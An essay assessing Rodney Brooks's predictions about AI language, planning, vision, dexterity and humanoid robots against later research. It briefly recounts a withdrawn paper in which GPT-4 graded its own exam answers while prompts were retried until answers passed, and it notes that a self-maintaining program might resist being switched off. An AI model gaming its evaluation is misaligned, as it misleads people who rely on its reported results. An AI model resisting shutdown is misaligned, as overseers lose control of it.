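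Brooks's boldest claim about reading was that an AI would take more than fifty years, until after 2068, to fulfill the requirements for an MIT degree. He was "supremely confident" of this because of how little had followed from an early success. In 1961 James Slagle, a student of Minsky's, wrote a program that did better than MIT undergraduates on the freshman calculus exam, but fifty-seven years later no program had come close to handling the rest of the curriculum. Slagle's program could do integrals, but its method could not be extended to history or chemistry. Brooks saw every later exam success the same way, as performance without competence.

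An episode in 2023 seemed to support Brooks's view. A group that included MIT researchers posted a paper reporting that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, had correctly answered every question in a test set drawn from MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses, excluding questions with images. Within days, three MIT students showed that some questions were impossible to answer as written and that some prompts contained near-copies of the question along with the answer. GPT-4 had also marked its own work, and the procedure kept trying new prompts until an answer passed. The authors withdrew the paper.

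Better evidence soon came from problems written too recently for a model to have memorized them. At the 2025 finals of the top university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported. AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a research problem that had been open since 1991.

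Slagle's program is a bad guide to what such systems can do next, because a single model can now also write an essay on the French Revolution and solve a chemistry problem. The written academic content of a degree, at least in mathematics and computer science, looks within reach decades before Brooks's date. But an MIT degree also requires laboratory work, physical education and, as Brooks pointed out, a swimming test, and MIT doesn't admit programs as students. So his prediction could come true in 2068 for reasons that have little to do with how well machines can read.

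### Planning the first dialysis ward

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks proposed the services logistics planner (SLP) as a test of general intelligence for a machine without a body. A hospital gives SLP a space on the floor plan and a pile of documents, and SLP has to produce the layout, equipment, staffing and opening hours, and an analysis of how people will behave there.

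The hard part for SLP is working out what the client forgets to mention, for example that waiting relatives get bored and that patients need different snacks before and after treatment. If traffic delays several patients at once, it can't just cancel their appointments, because they could die without dialysis. It also has to defend the important features when managers try to save money, and explain to an insurer how it checked the design against the fire code.

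Brooks stipulated that nobody had ever designed a dialysis ward before, because he expected enthusiasts to reply that a network could otherwise learn from thousands of existing wards. He wanted a task with almost no training examples, and noted that senior military officers get assignments like this when a war breaks out unexpectedly. A reader objected that people usually do such things badly the first time and improve later, so a machine that got all of it right at once would be superhuman. That seems correct, and a fairer test would compare SLP's first attempt with that of human planners.

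Nobody can run the test literally, because current models were trained on plenty of text about dialysis. The open mathematical problems are one substitute, since no solution existed for a model to copy. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) is closer to planning. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks, in which the model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. The model used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert attempt on each task.

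These results are strong evidence against the idea that a trained network can only rearrange solutions it has seen. They are weaker evidence about SLP, because the models could use a proof checker or a score to measure their progress. There is no such score for a ward, and some faults would appear only after months of use. Brooks gave no pass mark and wanted people to evaluate the planner over many years. A current chatbot can probably draft a sensible plan that mentions bored relatives, but it is still unknown whether one could manage a new kind of facility from planning to opening.

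### Conversation and company

Two of the four goals in Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* concern talking and getting along with people. The first is the language of a four-year-old. Children of that age follow hypotheticals and half-finished sentences, remember what people said many minutes ago, and enjoy nonsense. They also notice when a familiar voice sounds different. In a group, they can tell from someone's gaze that a remark is meant for them.

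Chatbots have far surpassed a four-year-old's command of words. The other half of Brooks's goal depends on timing, tone and sight, and a child's conversation at a noisy family dinner is much harder to match. Brooks treats these skills as one competence because they develop together in children, but machines learned the grammar of hypotheticals long before they could tell who was looking at whom.

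The social understanding of an eight-year-old includes the ability to pass the false-belief task. In this task, a child watches someone see a toy elephant in box A and leave the room. The experimenter then moves the elephant to box B and asks the child where the person will look for it on returning. To answer correctly, box A, the child must track a belief they know is false. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. In 2023 another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, had shown that an earlier model failed after trivial changes, such as making the container transparent. Brooks's goal also includes noticing what a stranger is trying to do and offering help without being asked, so even a perfect score on these tasks would not meet it.

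The last item in Part III, bonding with people, was the one Brooks called really speculative. His evidence was Kismet, a robot head that his student Cynthia Breazeal built for a PhD she defended in 2000. Kismet made eye contact, followed movement and detected tone of voice, but it understood no English and spoke only nonsense syllables. A volunteer who didn't know this still had a sort of conversation with it. He waited for his turn to speak, showed it his watch, and asked "Am I too close?" when it pulled back. Brooks concluded that a few simple, consistent cues are enough to engage a person. He compared this with dogs, which appear to have come to exploit the eye contact that helps people bond with their children.

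Today's AI companions are almost the opposite, with fluent language and often no face. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, 33% had used AI as a companion. So people bond with machines at least as readily as Brooks supposed, even when the machines have no body. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though we can't tell from a survey whether the companions caused it or lonely people sought them out. Brooks had asked whether people and robots could have true empathy for each other, but the popularity of companions is evidence only about how people feel toward machines.

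Brooks made one dated prediction about conversation. He expected an agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns to appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and in deployed systems in 2025. In January 2024 he decided that ChatGPT had achieved half of this, since it avoided recognizable patterns but remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. In his January 2026 scorecard, he wrote "I was too optimistic" and said LLMs would need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating.

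For once Brooks may have graded himself too harshly. Since 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations by adding relevant material from them to its input. This memory is crude and misses things, but the 2018 prediction doesn't require a model to update itself. It also doesn't require an agent that seems to understand "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", which Brooks asked for in 2026. He had already counted the other half of the prediction as met, but that is more doubtful, because chatbots have verbal habits that many readers now recognize within a paragraph.

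### Ongoing existence

Memory is part of Brooks's larger demand for programs that could look after their own needs and ensure their "ongoing existence". He complained in 2018 that AI systems were "transactional programs" that people ran when they wanted something. He repeated a joke that the Go champion Lee Sedol played AlphaGo with the support of a cup of coffee, while AlphaGo had the support of 200 engineers. The engineers found it processors, typed in the moves and restarted it when necessary. The Roomba could look after itself a little, by finding its charger and signalling for help when it got stuck.

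Software agents have moved some way in this direction. They can work through a task that would take a skilled person a day, recover from many of their own errors, and leave notes in files for the next session. But the underlying model usually starts each session unchanged, and it can use what it learned earlier only if it or the surrounding software saved that information. People still set most of the goals and pay for the computers. A program that secured its own existence would alarm many safety researchers, since it might resist being switched off. Brooks treats self-maintenance as an engineering requirement and doesn't discuss that risk.

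Brooks predicts that an AI system with an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse" will come no earlier than 2030. He explains only that no day would repeat another, and in 2018 he promised a separate post to say what he meant. He carried the prediction into his July 2026 tables without adding an explanation. An agent that keeps good notes already has days that differ from one another, but a mouse also finds food, avoids cats and learns continuously from both. Unless Brooks specifies which of these a program has to match, people can disagree about whether one has done so before 2030.

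## Seeing, handling things and working in a home

Brooks's other test of general intelligence is the elder care worker (ECW), a robot that lives with an old man named Rodney for ten or twenty years and gives him the physical help he needs to stay in his own home.

Part of ECW's job is to know who is in the house. It has to tell family, friends and delivery people from someone who shouldn't come in, often without seeing a face. If a man goes into a crowded room and someone in similar clothes comes out a minute later, ECW should guess it's him. It should also remember what doesn't change about people. Brooks contrasts it with his bank's cash machine, which had offered him Spanish at every visit for thirty years, though he had never chosen it.

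As Rodney weakens, ECW helps him in and out of bed and supports him in the bathroom. It has to lift a frail, unsteady and perhaps confused person, and decide in a split second which movements are safe and won't frighten him. If it notices one day that his pajamas are wet, Rodney might ask it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks expects early versions to follow a fixed rule in such cases, but he expects a truly intelligent ECW to weigh Rodney's privacy against his health and explain its decision.

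As with SLP, Brooks set no pass mark for ECW and wanted people to judge it over many years, just as nobody earns a PhD by passing one multiple-choice test. He also feared that people would game a test, as they had gamed the Turing test with simple chatbots, so he was content to let buyers decide which robot was best. This approach fits his distinction between performance and competence, but it delays any verdict, and buyers may be happy with a robot that does only one of ECW's jobs. For now, the evidence comes from narrower tests of sight and dexterity.

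### Color and shadow

At a US Senate hearing in June 2018, Senator Tom Carper showed a picture of a stop sign with a few pieces of black and white tape on it. A vision system for self-driving cars had mistaken it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Brooks argued that the system overlooked the fact that stop signs are red because it lacked color constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same color when the light on it changes.

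A camera records only the light that reaches it, which depends on both the surface and the lighting. For example, a pale square in shadow that receives 20 units of light and reflects 60% of it sends 12 units to the camera. A dark square in full light that receives 100 units and reflects 12% also sends 12. In a well-known picture by Ted Adelson of MIT, a green cylinder casts a shadow on a checkerboard, and two squares of the same gray look black and white. The viewer's brain allows for the shadow and concludes that the shaded square is paler, which would be correct for a real checkerboard.

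The stop sign is a weaker example. Telling red from white in daylight hardly requires color constancy, and researchers had worked out where to put the tape to fool that particular network. The network evidently relied on something other than color, but the example doesn't show why.

Brooks argued that deep learning would not learn color constancy from online images, because the training data had no labels for the true color of each small patch, and animals have the ability because evolution built it in. He thought researchers would make faster progress by building important modules in advance, and cited a list by Gary Marcus that includes representations of objects, causality, an understanding of what objects can be used for, and recognizing something wherever it appears in a picture. He also asked enthusiasts whether they would want the tax office to use a spreadsheet or a network trained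 on millions of spreadsheets. That is a good argument for programming arithmetic by hand, but nobody can write down the rules of vision nearly as completely.

Later studies mostly count against Brooks on color. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models that take both pictures and text. The models averaged only 58.8% on color constancy, but the best, such as GPT-4o, scored above 90% on color, size and shape constancy combined. Color scores rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. GPT-4o is from 2024, so these results are already old.

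*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared a neural network's color constancy with that of people in virtual reality. People memorized a gray lizard in neutral light and then had to find it among five lizards in colored light. Choosing the lizard with the same surface color counted as 100% constancy, and choosing the one that sent the same light to the eye as the original counted as zero. Both did well in ordinary scenes and got worse when the researchers removed certain cues, such as the way a lizard's immediate background changes color with the light. But the network had learned from computer-generated scenes with known surface colors, the labels Brooks said were missing, so the study shows that a network can learn color constancy but not that online images are enough to learn it from.

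Vision models also respond to the checkerboard much as people do. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, showed new drawings of 25 illusions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When asked about the physical facts, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When asked which checkerboard square looked lighter, it almost always favored the illusory side if it picked one, even after the prompt had stated the truth. Its answer also switched sides when Watanabe reversed the shadow. However, the models may have learned these answers from how people describe such pictures. They reported the famous illusory triangle in at least 90% of cases where Watanabe had altered the drawing so that people wouldn't see one.

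*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) studied shininess and metallic appearance instead of color. People and models saw an object and chose which of two others was made of the same material. When the lighting changed, the best of 12 open models was right 79.9% of the time and people 77.3%. When the shape changed, people were right 83.1% of the time and the best model 74.1%.

None of the open models has a hand-built module for constancy, so Brooks was probably wrong that researchers needed to build one. He partly conceded this in 2025, when he wrote that image labelling had improved radically after researchers dropped explicit treatments of shape, shading and color constancy. He added that they had kept one built-in structure, which let the networks of that period learn each pattern once for the whole picture. That structure is on Marcus's list.

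Brooks's goal of matching a two-year-old's object recognition requires more than constancy. A two-year-old can recognize a chair unlike any she has seen before, or decide that a rock will do as a seat. At one of his talks, Brooks held up a key and asked a two-year-old what it was, and she told him. Today's chatbots can usually answer such questions from a photograph. Brooks also says that a child who sees one giraffe, even as a drawing or a toy, will recognize giraffes forever. A model can compare a new picture with one in its input, as in the materials test, but it usually doesn't retain the comparison after the session. Giraffes are also unsuitable for testing this ability, because the training data already includes thousands of them.

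### Hands, furniture and faults

Brooks compared two robot hands made forty years apart. He had programmed one at Stanford in 1977, and his company Rethink Robotics was selling the other in 2017. Both had two parallel fingers that a screw moved together and apart. He added that a person with a cheap plastic reach grabber was more dexterous than any robot hand in history. The grabber is itself a very simple hand, so if he was right, robots lacked good control even more than good hands.

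Brooks's goal is for robots to have the dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tell at a glance whether something needs one hand, two hands or both arms and the chest. Children of that age can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks, fold clothes and safely pick up a cat. According to Brooks, no robot in 2018 could do any of these things in a new place with unfamiliar objects.

He was just as unimpressed by a robot that had assembled IKEA furniture, since graduate students had unpacked the parts and spent months preparing it. For ECW, the job would have nine steps:

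1. Notice that a delivery has arrived.
2. Get the boxes up any steps and into the house.
3. Open them without damaging the parts.
4. Find the instructions and turn the pages.
5. Understand the instructions.
6. Lay out the pieces in a convenient order.
7. Hold two or three pieces together while joining them.
8. Find the right tools.
9. Use the tools skillfully.

A chatbot can now usually explain the instructions and suggest a layout for the pieces. Nearly all the other steps need a capable body, and the robot has to complete all nine steps in the same house.

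Brooks also wanted ECW to notice faults, such as a toilet that won't flush, and call the right person. He knew of no robot that would realize the roof had blown off. He thought people diagnose faults by running a rough simulation in their heads. A chatbot can often suggest what is wrong with the toilet, but someone still has to notice the problem and ask. Brooks considered maps the easiest of his seven hard problems. ECW would have to find its way without GPS, which attackers can disrupt, and work out where Rodney could walk or use a wheelchair.

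### The dispute over humanoids

Companies that build humanoid robots say the robots can step into people's jobs without anyone rearranging the workplace. To do that, the robots need hands about as good as ours. In 2025, Figure and Tesla planned to teach their robots dexterity with videos of people. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing chores such as folding T-shirts. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, published that September, Brooks argues that such videos are the wrong data and that the robots will learn the wrong thing from them.

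Brooks says that in each of deep learning's three great successes (speech recognition, image labelling and LLMs), engineers first converted the raw signal into a useful form. For speech, they cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods from telephone research. People had long known how to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing, but nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This takes her seven seconds normally, but with her fingertips numbed she fumbles and takes four times as long.

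The robots learn a policy, a rule that goes directly from the current sensor readings to the next movement. Brooks suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, but this is the less developed part of his case.

Figure replies that a humanoid sees and moves much like a person, so skills should transfer from everyday video. The roboticist Christian Hubicki said Tesla's multiple camera angles probably capture details such as finger joint positions. Neither point explains how a robot would learn how hard to squeeze. A reader of Brooks's blog made a better objection. The reader argued that skeptics once said machines couldn't master language without experiencing the things words refer to, and LLMs proved them wrong, so enough video might likewise teach robots dexterity. But the reader acknowledged that there is no internet's worth of data on dexterity, and that mistakes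 do more harm in the physical world.

The match videos support Brooks less than he suggests, because the woman did light the match with numb fingertips. When another reader asked whether slow robots might still be useful, he answered that he wasn't arguing about speed and that current methods could not learn the tasks at all, which the videos can't show. The reach grabber also fits his argument poorly, since it has no touch sensors and its user feels only some force through the handle. His argument is strongest against training with ordinary cameras alone, and he told a third reader that he had no objection to other sensors.

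His second worry is that a robot may fall. Doubling a robot's size in every dimension increases its mass eightfold, and Brooks says the energy goes up at least as much. The energy of a fall goes up sixteenfold, because the robot also falls twice as far. He advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking humanoid. Pressing an emergency stop button may itself make a balancing robot fall, because it cuts the power.

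In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks listed twelve more reasons for doubt, including remote-controlled demonstrations and batteries that last only minutes. Some were already too broad when he wrote them. He said humanoids couldn't recharge themselves or get up after a fall, but the Chinese company UBTech had shown one changing its own battery in 2025, and some smaller models could stand up again. He also predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would still be "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. It is unclear what would disprove this, because he allows for marked improvement before then.

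Both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it. Brooks's company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he writes that investors have asked why they should fund it when humanoids will soon take over. The company also reprints his forecast on its website. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that Tesla's humanoid could bring in $30 trillion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Brooks calls Musk's vision "pure fantasy thinking". Marcus agreed that home humanoids would be mostly demonstrations in 2026, but he cited Brooks for this, so his agreement isn't independent. Doubts from manufacturers are stronger evidence because the manufacturers have an interest in promoting humanoids. In December 2025, for example, the head of Weave Robotics compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer.

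### Robots outside the laboratory

In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, Brooks uses the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima as evidence of what robots could do in a real emergency. He describes how iRobot donated six robots one week after the tsunami. Four were 18-kilogram PackBots, which opened doors, measured radiation and sent back pictures of dials that nobody could safely approach. Sometimes a second robot had to relay the signal. The two larger robots moved debris and ran an industrial vacuum cleaner. The Japanese roboticist Satoshi Tadokoro said that the shutdown would have taken considerably longer without the PackBots.

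Operators decided where the robots went and how they handled each door. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* describes an anonymous operator's account, in which technicians also entered areas of high radiation to deploy remote-controlled robots. The software could build maps, plan paths, turn a robot upright after a fall and send it back along its route if it lost contact. Brooks contrasts this with the humanoids that companies showed on stage, each run by about six hidden people, with props that had to be placed to the millimeter. The example reflects well on a company he cofounded, but he is open about how much the operators did.

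In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could clean up kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The robots had wheels, two arms and simple two-fingered grippers, and had learned partly from demonstrations in about a hundred other homes. They put dishes in sinks and made beds, though not reliably. This is progress toward what Brooks asked for in 2018, a robot that works in a new place with new objects. But the robots couldn't climb steps, and their tasks didn't include physically supporting a person.

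### The robot predictions

Five of Brooks's predictions from January 2018 concern robots like these:

| Robot | Date | Brooks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Still open; suction grippers have improved, but hands with jointed fingers very slowly |
| Gets around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet |
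| Gives old people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Marked correct early |
| Carries a package from the vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration; 2028 marked correct early |
| Seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Still open, with no new comment |

In July 2026 Brooks wrote that the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because no laboratory had demonstrated one. Slow progress can't make a "no earlier than" date wrong, so he seems to be treating these dates as when he expected the robots to arrive. By that standard, he was too optimistic about most of the dates in the table, as he admits. He is most disappointed by the lack of robots to help the elderly, because many people now aged between 40 and 65 may have nobody to look after them.

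Brooks's statement that no laboratory has shown a robot finding its way around ordinary homes is probably still true, but partly because he doesn't count small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children and useless for household work. But his 2018 prediction was only about whether a robot could get around, and he had himself praised a four-legged robot for climbing stairs blind. He finds the single-floor navigation of Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum impressive, and Physical Intelligence's robots have worked in unfamiliar rooms. Nobody seems to have shown one robot that handles steps, clutter and narrow gaps in many ordinary homes. In a convincing test, outsiders would choose the homes and count how often the robot needed rescuing.

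The prediction about the robot dog will be the hardest to judge. Whether a robot "seems" faithful depends on its owner, and people already form attachments to chatbots. Some owners may consider the prediction wrong long before 2048, while Brooks, who says robots are "not at all there", may disagree.
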